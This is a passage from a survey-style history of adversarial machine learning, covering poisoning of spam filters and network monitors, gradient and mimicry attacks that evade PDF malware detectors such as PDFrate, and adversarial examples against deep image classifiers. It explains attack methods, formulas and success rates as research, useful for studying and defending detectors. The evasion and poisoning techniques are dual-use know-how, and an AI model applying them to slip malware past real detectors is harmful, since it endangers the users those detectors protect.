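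The data is the part most plausibly kept secret, since organisations often protect it for other reasons. Attackers may still know a good deal about it, because they contribute some of it themselves and can find out which words are common in email generally. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set. The paper calls this generally unrealistic, but adds that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same distribution.

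How a detector is trained also affects what stays secret. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a detector trained centrally for all customers learns about new threats sooner than one trained separately for each customer, which sees few examples. But an attacker who can obtain the central detector can test an intrusion on it in private and expect the same result against every customer. Commercial malware detectors are mostly trained centrally, so they face this risk.

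Kerckhoffs' principle, taken to its limit, would mean assuming an attacker who knows everything. Huang and colleagues warn that an analysis based only on such an attacker may be too pessimistic about what real opponents can do, because the attacker can reconstruct the exact classifier and design the best possible attack. Nelson goes further in his thesis, saying that such an analysis may give an unnecessarily bleak view of whether to use learning at all. He proposes testing attackers at several levels of knowledge, including the highest, and measuring what each gains. The group did this in two studies of poisoning.

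### Poisoning a spam filter

The first study attacked SpamBayes, one of the filters Wittel and Wu had tested. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried to make the filter block legitimate mail. An attacker might do this to annoy people until they switch the filter off and see the spam again, or to stop a competitor's bid from reaching a customer.

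The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam. No one has to be tricked into a wrong label. The basic score that SpamBayes gives a word can be written as

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. Take a filter trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and suppose that the attacker adds 101 emails. A rare word that appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam goes from a score of 0 to 0.98. A common word that appeared in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spams only goes from 0.20 to 0.23. (SpamBayes also moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which softens the effect.) Any particular rare word is unlikely to turn up in the next legitimate message, but most messages contain several rare words,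 so an attacker who poisons nearly all of them can do great damage.

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a whole vocabulary and needs to know little more than the victim's language. Nelson and colleagues used an English dictionary and, in a better-informed version, the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. Adding 101 emails containing the Usenet words to 10,000 training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

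In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block one future message and guesses some of its words, such as the names of a competitor's products. In a test on only 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

Barreno and colleagues reported further experiments in 2010, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and attack emails making up 1% of the training data. The table shows the share of legitimate messages that the filter still labelled legitimate, rather than "spam" or "unsure". For focused attacks, it counts only the targeted messages. The last column concerns a defence called RONI.

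| Attack | No defence | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words known | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% known | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

Knowledge therefore mattered much more to an attacker who wanted to block one message than to one who only wanted to make the filter useless. But the "1%" makes the dictionary attacks look subtler than they were. Nelson and colleagues admit that the attack emails were enormous. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail, so a simple check on message length might have caught them.

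### Rejecting training data that does harm

RONI stands for Reject On Negative Impact. To check a new training message, the defender trains one classifier without it and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a "quiz" set of messages with known labels. The 2010 version repeats this on several small samples of the mailbox and rejects the message if the average change in accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the median change for ordinary messages.

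RONI rejected every dictionary email. It also rejected about 3% of the training messages that were not part of the attack, which reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%, so some ordinary messages had apparently been making it worse at detecting spam.

It did much worse against focused attacks, catching 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. This is probably because a focused attack makes the filter misclassify one future message, and the quiz set may contain nothing like that message. A malware detector would have the same difficulty with an attacker who wanted only one planned file to pass.

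The defence also made training take about a hundred times as long, though Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their implementation. They worried that RONI might reject the first correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam, because these could look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam. It could reject the first examples of a new malware family for a similar reason. The results against dictionary attacks are impressive, but the attacker in these tests did not know about RONI and did not try to get around it.

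### Poisoning a network monitor

The second study, *Antidote* by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), examined an integrity attack on a detector that learns normal network traffic patterns and flags large deviations. The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data varies most. Each data point lists the traffic on 54 links of Abilene, an American research network, during one time window. The detector treats variation along the main directions as normal and flags a point that varies too much in other directions.

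The attacker plans to flood one route through the network. During the training period, they send extra traffic, or "chaff", along that route in uneven amounts. This adds a lot of variation there, which tilts PCA's main directions towards the route, so a later flood looks more like normal traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the link where the chaff enters and adds more when the link is already busy, which increases the variation further. The third attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could know this in practice, but it provides a worst case for this type of poisoning.

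The detector originally missed 3.67% of the floods. Huang and colleagues report that it missed 28% after a locally informed attacker raised the average traffic on the links by 10%. The best plan Nelson found for the all-knowing attacker also puts chaff only on the target route, and uses the extra knowledge just to decide how much to send and when. In this case, a modest and realistic amount of knowledge was enough to do serious damage.

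An attacker with more time could be less conspicuous. If the defender retrained every week, the attacker could start with very little chaff and add slightly more each week, so that each new detector accepted more than the last. Huang and colleagues call this "boiling frog" poisoning. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% raised the rate of missed floods considerably within a few weeks.

The defence, also called Antidote, replaces ordinary PCA with a version that measures spread by medians, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. It roughly halved the attacker's success rate, but detected somewhat less than ordinary PCA without poisoning.

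### Evasion in the real world

Huang and colleagues studied poisoning more closely than evasion, although they knew that spammers mostly used evasion. Their main contribution on evasion was a list of reasons why the theory of near-optimal evasion, which Lowd and Meek began and the Berkeley group extended, does not describe what real attackers face.

One reason is that every query has to be a real object, such as an email or a program, rather than a list of features. An attacker who has worked out which features to aim for must then construct an object that has them. Huang and colleagues left for future research the question of how an attacker can invert the feature mapping to design real objects that correspond to the desired queries.

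The inversion is hard even for someone who knows exactly how the detector computes its features. Many different objects may share one list of features, and some lists correspond to no object. For example, many malware detectors use byte frequencies, which must add up to 1 across all the byte values in a file, so one frequency cannot rise while all the others stay the same. A search that changes one feature at a time would constantly produce lists that no file can match. A malware author must also keep the file working.

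Barreno and colleagues had suggested in 2006 that a mapping that is hard to reason about might make it difficult to generate useful attack points, even with full knowledge of the classifier. The difficulty looked like a possible source of protection then, but by 2011 it had become a gap in the theory that researchers would have to fill before they could say how secure a detector was.

The number of queries needed for near-optimal evasion is another obstacle. It grows at least in proportion to the number of features, even against linear classifiers, and a filter may use hundreds of thousands of words as features. Even one query per word, which the theory would count as efficient, could be too many for a real attacker.

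Real attackers rarely need a near-optimal result. A spammer wants a message that gets through and still sells, and can stop at the first one that does. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how far an attacker can reduce the cost of evasion with a fixed number of queries. This would be more useful to a defender than a theorem about the minimum cost, because a defender can limit queries, for example by capping the number of files one user may submit.

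Attackers must build real objects, which makes evasion harder than in the theory, but they can accept any workable result, which makes it easier. Huang and colleagues had no measurements to show which effect is larger for malware.

Huang and colleagues mentioned two types of defence that looked promising. One makes the classifier's answers partly random, and the other recognises suspicious queries and returns misleading answers. Battista Biggio and colleagues had trained several classifiers on random parts of the data and features and combined their verdicts. In a spam-filtering test, the combination was no more accurate than a single classifier on ordinary mail but resisted attack much better. However, nobody had shown that an attacker necessarily needs more queries to beat a randomised classifier. Barreno and colleagues had already cautioned that randomness does not remove information from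 the answers and only makes it harder for the attacker to extract. Huang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion.

### What the taxonomy leaves coarse

The Berkeley papers describe the poisoning attacker in some detail, with two models of capability, three parts of knowledge, and experiments that vary the knowledge step by step. They give no comparable description of the evasion attacker. Their taxonomy classes evasion as an exploratory integrity attack whether the attacker has copied all of the detector's weights, can only submit files and read the verdicts, or has only a public collection of similar files.

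The differences between these attackers can be large, as Lowd and Meek had found when they compared spammers with and without test messages. It also matters whether an attacker sees the detector's score or only its verdict. Suppose an attacker adds only a help page to the malicious app in the invented example. The detector still flags the app, so an attacker who sees only the verdict cannot tell that the change helped, while one who sees the score can.

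The word "exploratory" adds to the confusion because it suggests that the attacker probes the detector, but an attacker with a complete copy may never need to query the original.

The axes also leave out the size of the change. Adding two features to an app counts as an integrity attack, and so does rewriting it from scratch, which may take months instead of minutes. Huang and colleagues discuss the effort evasion takes, but as a separate line of research rather than as part of the classification. The violations also assume a detector with two classes. Barreno and colleagues limited themselves to that case because extending the analysis of errors to more classes is not straightforward. If a classifier that names malware families mistakes a password stealer for a nuisance advertising program, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative in the usual sense, yet it could lead a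 security team to ignore a serious infection.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues listed two open questions about secrecy. They asked whether all exploratory attacks become trivial for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and which remain possible for an attacker with none. Answering these questions for malware would take experiments that varied the attacker's knowledge while keeping the detector the same, as the group had done for poisoning.

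## Gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors, 2012 to 2014

Malicious PDFs became the main test case for experiments of this kind. A malicious PDF exploits a fault in the program that opens it, often through an embedded script. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) gives two reasons for the choice. PDFs were the most dangerous carriers of malware from 2010 to 2014, apart from programs themselves, and they are easy to alter. Software can update a PDF by appending new objects, although removing an object may corrupt the file.

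### The belief that non-linear detectors resist evasion

Up to 2012, the theory of evasion covered linear classifiers and those whose flagged or accepted inputs form a convex set. It did not cover most other non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the idea that such classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones was becoming popular.

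*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) described a detector whose features record which structural elements a PDF contains. In a test on about 129,000 files, it caught 99.9% of the malicious ones and flagged about 0.01% of the benign ones. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. A linear SVM adds up weights, like the invented five-feature detector, but this one used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to the training files, so its boundary can curve.

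Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade the detector, assuming an attacker who knows the model completely but can only add content. They picked the benign file that the detector accepted most confidently and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The number of misses rose from 28 to 30. The same attack cut the accuracy of a linear SVM to about 50%. They had no mathematical explanation, but suspected that the kernel hides the features that matter behind a transformation that is hard to invert. They also suggested that the easier a classifier is to interpret, the easier it is to evade.

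The test was weaker than it looked, because every malicious file was disguised in the same way and the attack took no account of how the RBF machine's score responded to each change. Biggio and Roli point out that surviving an attack designed for a different kind of classifier is little evidence that a detector would survive a stronger one designed for its own kind. The detector's own ten-week field trial had also shown that malicious structures could lie on the benign side of the boundary. In one week it missed 1,842 malicious files with the same structure, because their shared feature list lay just on that side, though the files had not necessarily been aimed at the detector.

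Šrndić and Laskov themselves helped overturn the belief later that year. They joined Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson of the Berkeley group and four others to write *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which attacked kernel machines and neural networks directly.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

That attack applies a general framework for testing classifiers, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) set out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They wanted designers to simulate attacks before releasing a classifier instead of waiting for real ones. The designer first describes the attacker in three parts:

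- **Goal.** This combines the type of violation and the specificity from the Berkeley taxonomy, and turns them into a quantity to maximise, such as the share of malicious files that pass.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, and the classifier's answers to queries. The designer decides about each separately.
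- **Capability.** The designer states whether the attacker can alter training or test data, how many examples of each class, and which features by how much. Some features cannot change independently, and malware must keep working.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli assume a rational attacker, who chooses the strategy that best achieves the attacker's goal within the limits of the attacker's knowledge and capability. Choosing an attack strategy is therefore an optimisation problem. The table applies the framework to their own spam-filter example and to the PDF attack.

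| | Spam filter | PDF detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Get as much spam as possible through | Give a malicious file the lowest possible score |
| **Knowledge** | Features, weights and threshold | Either the whole classifier, or only its features and type |
| **Capability** | Add or disguise up to a set number of words per message | Add up to a set number of keywords per file, remove none |
| **Strategy** | Change the words with the largest weights first | Follow the gradient of the score |

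In the spam example, Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared eight linear filters, built with two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Every filter failed completely once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words per message, but some got worse much more slowly than others. The best was a logistic regression filter (another kind of linear classifier) with a 20,000-word vocabulary, which would not have stood out in an ordinary accuracy test. Biggio and Roli call a plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve.

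The 2013 paper tests two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge, or white-box attacker, knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. One with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects files similar to the training data, trains a surrogate classifier on them and modifies malware to evade the surrogate, hoping that it will also evade the target. If the attacker can query the target, they can label the collected files with its verdicts so that the surrogate copies its mistakes.

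*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a book chapter on the same framework, treats perfect knowledge as the worst case. However, a simulated attack reveals the worst case only if its search finds the best evasion, which it may not.

Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the detector. Code that is added to a program but never runs has no effect on a detector that monitors the program's behaviour, so the attacker must at least know what kind of features the detector uses.

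### Following the gradient

Lowd and Meek had looked for the cheapest input that passes. Biggio and colleagues instead fix the budget and look for the input with the lowest score:

x* = argmin g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here g is the detector's score, x⁰ is the original feature list, d is a distance measure and d_max is the perturbation budget. The detector flags files that score above zero. An attacker with limited knowledge uses the surrogate's score in place of g. Biggio and colleagues minimise the score because a slight change to the threshold would let the defender stop a file that only just passes.

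The gradient of g lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases. The attack uses it as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current feature list.
2. Take a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest.
3. If the step exceeds the budget or breaks another constraint, move back to an allowed point.
4. Repeat until a step hardly lowers the score.

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b and the gradient is w, the list of weights, which is the same for every file. In the invented detector, the gradient is (3, 2, 1, −2, −1.5), so an attacker who can only add features adds the help page first and then the language menu.

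An RBF machine compares the file x with training files xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

gradient = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

The label yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is the importance assigned to the file during training, and γ determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. Suppose there are only two training files and two features, the numbers of script and font keywords. The malicious file has counts (3, 0) and the benign one (1, 4). Both have an importance of 1, b is 0 and γ is 0.1.

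The attacker wants to disguise a file with the counts (3, 1), which scores 0.63. The gradient there is about (0.11, −0.34), so adding scripts would raise the score and adding fonts would lower it. The table shows what happens when the attacker adds fonts.

| Fonts added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0.63 | 0.22 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.42 |

The file passes after two additions. The fifth addition raises the score again because the file is now moving away from the benign example. When the boundary is curved, the best direction changes as the file moves, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after each step, which is a short calculation. The attacker does not need to invert the kernel's transformation, which Šrndić and Laskov had correctly described as hard to invert.

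### The pull towards benign files

Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change raises the score but the detector still flags the file. It can also move into parts of the feature space that contain few or no real files. The training data does little to determine the surrogate's scores there, so the surrogate may accept a file that the target would flag.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards closeness to known benign files:

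F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign files, k is a similarity that decreases with distance, and h determines how quickly it decreases. The attacker now minimises F instead of g. When λ is 0, this is the original attack, and a larger λ pulls the file more strongly towards the benign ones. Biggio and colleagues call the new term the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors.

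They illustrated the effect of the mimicry term with images of handwritten digits, using a linear SVM that distinguished threes from sevens. Without the term, the attack turned a three into an image that was classified as a seven but hardly looked like one. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, but the score fell more slowly, so an attacker who uses the term has to make more changes.

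### The experiment on 1,000 PDFs

For the main test, Biggio and colleagues randomly split 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords appeared in the file, capped at 100. Because objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, the attack could only increase these counts, a rule they wrote as x⁰ ≤ x. They measured the distance between the original and modified files as the total number of added keywords, and allowed up to 50. They set each detector's threshold for a 0.5% false positive rate.

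With perfect knowledge, the attack evaded linear SVMs almost every time after only 5 to 10 keyword additions. It kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached its maximum, then moved on to the next. SVMs with RBF kernels took somewhat more additions to evade, but they also failed as the number allowed grew. With limited knowledge, the attacker trained each surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and the success rate was only slightly lower.

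These conditions favoured the attacker in one respect, because the surrogate's files came from the same small collection as the target's, and a real attacker's files might be less similar. The collection was also too small to measure false positives precisely. Each test half contained about 250 benign files, so a rate of 0.5% meant only one or two false alarms. The attack altered lists of keyword counts rather than the PDFs themselves. Biggio and colleagues thought it straightforward to produce PDFs matching the altered counts, but warned that other kinds of features would be harder to turn back into files.

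The mimicry term made the attack on linear SVMs less efficient, since the attack already worked without it. Against SVMs with an RBF kernel, the term could help a good deal by steering the search away from points where it would get stuck.

### Why neural networks looked robust

Without the mimicry term, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than SVMs. The reason lies in how they produce a score. The networks in this study had one hidden layer, and computed a final sum h that they squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

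g = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

Every entry in the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at the boundary, where g is 0.5, but only about 0.000045 for a file that the network flags with great confidence, say with h = 10. The score then hardly changes whatever the attacker adds, and the attack stops after a few steps because it seems to make no progress.

Where g is flat, an evasion may still be nearby and easy to construct, but this search cannot find it. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, which still gives a direction where g is flat, the attack succeeded far more often at both levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows the network could also minimise h instead of g. This ranks files in the same order and removes the factor g(1 − g) from the gradient, although similar factors from the hidden layer remain. Researchers later found the same problem, now known as gradient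 masking, in many proposed defences.

Both the RBF machine in the earlier mimicry test and the neural networks in this one had looked safe because the attacks that failed against them were weak.

### A deployed detector: PDFrate

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, next tested whether such attacks work on a system that somebody else had built and put online. They attacked PDFrate, a free service that scored user-submitted PDFs. Smutz and Stavrou (2012), who designed it, had presented it as a robust classifier in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*. PDFrate used 202 features, such as file size, the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. The classifier was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious".

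In some ways PDFrate was an easy target. Smutz and Stavrou had published descriptions of 135 features, one of the training sets was public, and the model that Šrndić and Laskov attacked did not seem to be retrained. But the attackers could alter only 68 features, 33 of which they could only increase.

Šrndić and Laskov defined scenarios by whether the attacker knows the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C). They tested the four scenarios in which the attacker knows at least some of the features. Attackers who did not know the training data used a substitute dataset of the same size, and those who did not know the classifier used a support vector machine with an RBF kernel as a surrogate.

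Šrndić and Laskov (2014) tried two attacks on PDFrate. The first was the gradient attack with the mimicry term. PDFrate is a random forest, which has no gradient, so they could run this attack only on surrogate SVMs. (Researchers later attacked PDFrate with a genetic search, which needs no gradient.) The second was a simpler mimicry attack, which changed a malicious file's feature values to match those of a benign file as far as possible. They tried this with 30 benign files and kept the version that did best against the attacker's own model. Both attacks ran offline, so PDFrate received only the finished files.

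The test used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%. The table shows the median score after the more successful attack in each scenario.

| Scenario | Attacker's own model | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: features only | SVM, substitute data | Gradient | 34% |
| FC: features and classifier | Random forest, substitute data | Mimicry | 37% |
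| FT: features and training data | SVM, original data | Gradient | 29% |
| FTC: all three | Random forest, original data | Mimicry | 28% |

In each of these cases, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. An independent analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. PDFrate had no official threshold, so its operators could have caught more of the files by lowering theirs, but they would also have had more false alarms.

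Knowing more than the features helped the attacker surprisingly little. The attack did slightly worse in scenario FC than in F, but only because it used the random forest in FC, which ruled out the gradient method. An attacker who knew the classifier could still have attacked an SVM instead. The surrogate in F was a poor copy of PDFrate. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly and labeled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files benign before they were changed. Attacking it still brought the median PDFrate score down to 34%.

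The training data was more useful for predicting whether an attack would work. In scenario FC, the attacker's own random forest gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. In scenario FTC, where the attacker had the original training data, the two figures were 29% and 28%, so the attacker could test an attack privately and know almost exactly what score to expect from PDFrate.

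Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features matters most. Their results support this only indirectly, because they did not test an attacker who lacked that knowledge. They knew of no technique for such an attack and left it to future work.

The study also bears on the 2013 belief that an RBF kernel protects against evasion. The gradient attack pushed all 100 files far into the benign side of the surrogate RBF SVMs, and Šrndić and Laskov thought it would very probably have achieved perfect evasion if PDFrate had used such an SVM. The surrogates used different features from the pair's earlier detector, so the study did not repeat the original test, but the kernel alone gave no protection.

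### The file the attacker wanted and the file the attacker got

Huang and colleagues had asked how an attacker could build a real object to match a chosen list of features. For PDFrate, Šrndić and Laskov could do this only approximately. They completed each attack in feature space, then made a PDF whose features were as close to the result as they could get. The table shows some values from one file.

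| Feature | Original | Intended | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| End-of-object markers | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of first form keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

Some of the intended values were impossible, such as a negative file size. Others contradicted each other. For example, the attack called for an author name of length 0 with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, so the actual name had 11 characters. The form keyword never moved, but its relative position changed because the file became about ten times as long.

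The altered files still evaded PDFrate, so an attacker does not need to match the target exactly. But an attack can depend on changes that no real file can reproduce. Smutz and Stavrou had considered an attacker who gives the most important features random values typical of benign files. When Šrndić and Laskov applied this attack to the feature lists, it badly damaged the accuracy of their copy of the classifier. The attack was mostly ineffective when they built real PDFs, so testing it on feature lists alone would have greatly exaggerated the danger. In the real files, they could alter only five of the ten most important features, and each alteration changed other features too.

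Smutz and Stavrou had also proposed a defence against that attack, an early form of adversarial training in which they altered some of the malicious training files as an attacker would. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the defence worked against the attack it was designed for, but the classifier's accuracy was below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Training on examples of the mimicry attack restored the classifier's resistance, but Šrndić and Laskov considered it unrealistic to expect a defender to guess the right attack in advance.

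## Papernot et al. on attacks against deep networks, 2013 to 2016

The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments had one hidden layer. By then, much larger networks with many layers, called deep neural networks, were the best available method for recognising objects in photographs. Each unit in a deep network adds up weighted inputs from the layer below and applies a simple function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The researchers who first reported that tiny changes to an image could fool such a network were not working on security.

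### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied what deep networks learn from images. Biggio and Roli recount that the group looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and expected to see a different background or a differently shaped object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples.

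Let x be the image, with pixel intensities between 0 and 1, let r be the change, and let l be the wrong label that the researcher wants. The problem is then to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method, to minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term keeps the change small, and the second moves the network's output towards the label l. They tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still made the network assign the label l.

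The search succeeded for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled altered photographs of quite different things as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

Random changes did far less harm than chosen ones. A network still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time when noise made the images hardly readable, but chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong made it wrong every time. A developer who tested the network only with noisy images would have found it very robust.

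Some of the examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six classifiers and gave them to the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, and were highest between simple linear classifiers. Between two networks that differed only in the width of their layers, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Stronger random noise fooled neither network, so the effect is real, but it is weaker than later accounts suggest. Papernot and colleagues, for example, wrote that an adversarial sample made for one network is also likely to fool networks of a different design. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found little transfer between networks that classify photographs, compared with earlier work on digits.

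### One step along the gradient

Many people blamed the problem on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Take a classifier that adds up weights, and change its input x by a small amount η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. For a digit with 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the rise is 7.84. An image with ten times as many pixels would give ten times the rise for the same ε, so pixel changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

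Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss J as if it were linear near the image and took a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs one gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many.

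With an ε of 0.25, the method fooled one type of deep network on 89.4% of handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. With an ε of 0.1, the method fooled a similar network on 87% of small colour photographs.

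The method was fast enough to use during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both altered and ordinary digits, its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. These figures measure resistance only to the attack used in training, and Smutz and Stavrou's PDF detector had passed the same kind of test before a different attack defeated it. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that more strongly non-linear models, such as RBF networks, would be less vulnerable, but the PDF attack had already evaded support vector machines with RBF kernels.

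The fast gradient sign method makes a small change to every feature. This suits images but not most malware features, which cannot change by small amounts because, for example, an app either requests a permission or does not.

### Who found the weakness first

Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek had fooled linear spam filters about ten years before Szegedy and colleagues presented their results at a conference in 2014, and the PDF attack of 2013 had already used gradients to evade neural networks. Yet by 2017 many papers treated 2014 as the start of adversarial machine learning, which Biggio and Roli call the field's main misconception. They add that deep learning researchers later rediscovered other techniques that security researchers knew. These included the use of a surrogate to attack a model whose own gradients are useless, and the repeated gradient step with a return to the allowed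 region, which the PDF attack had used. Biggio and Roli also see little difference between adversarial training and how Dalvi and colleagues had adapted their filter to simulated attacks.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in the question, since Biggio led the 2013 work and Roli co-wrote it. But *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the image literature, agrees that the field was well established before 2014 and says that researchers now writing about deep networks seem unaware of it. The evidence for the earlier date is very strong for evasion in general.

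Priority is harder to settle for gradient attacks against neural networks. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues both published in 2013, and Biggio and Roli themselves describe the discoveries as parallel. Their timeline counts only publication at reviewed conferences and in journals, so it dates the work of Szegedy and colleagues to 2014 instead of December 2013. They also say that Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against non-linear classifiers. However, that demonstration used a linear support vector machine, and the paper's non-linear targets classified PDFs. Szegedy and colleagues' new contribution was to show that changes too small to see could fool large, accurate networks, and that some of the same images fooled networks trained on entirely different data.

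The two groups also had different ideas about what an attack should look for. The smallest change that alters the label shows how sensitive a network is. But a malware author has no reason to stop at the smallest change, so Biggio and Roli argue that security tests should look for the most confident error within a limit on the changes allowed, as the PDF attack had done. Carlini and Wagner later broke several defences with such high-confidence attacks.

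### Four goals

Papernot and colleagues presented their paper at a security conference in Saarbrücken in March 2016. They cited the Berkeley taxonomy and the framework of Biggio, Fumera and Roli, but noted that the latter dealt with two-class methods such as support vector machines rather than deep networks. Their own threat model is a grid, with the attacker's goals along one side and the attacker's capabilities along the other. They list four goals, from easiest to hardest:

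- **Confidence reduction.** The network becomes less sure of its answer.
- **Misclassification.** The network gives any wrong label.
- **Targeted misclassification.** The attacker produces an input of any kind that gets one chosen label. For example, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made images that looked like noise to people but that a network confidently labelled as a television.
- **Source/target misclassification.** The attacker takes a particular input, such as a picture of a 3, and makes the network give it a chosen label, such as 7. The ostrich images are examples.

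For a detector with only two classes, most of these distinctions disappear. A malware author starts with a particular malicious program and wants the label "benign", which is the only wrong label, so misclassification and source/target misclassification are the same. Confidence reduction is still separate, since a change can lower a malicious file's score without getting it past the detector.

The distinctions matter again for a classifier that names malware families. Making one family look like another is a source/target misclassification in the grid, but it did not fit well on the Berkeley axes.

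"Targeted" and "integrity" changed meaning between the frameworks. Huang and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker cares about particular inputs, while in Papernot and colleagues' grid the word refers to a particular output. Biggio and Roli keep the older meaning and describe errors as "specific" or "generic" instead. For Huang and colleagues, an integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted. Papernot and colleagues use "integrity" for the correctness of any output, so their grid would also cover an attack that makes a harmless app look malicious, which Huang and colleagues would class as an availability attack.

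### Five levels of capability

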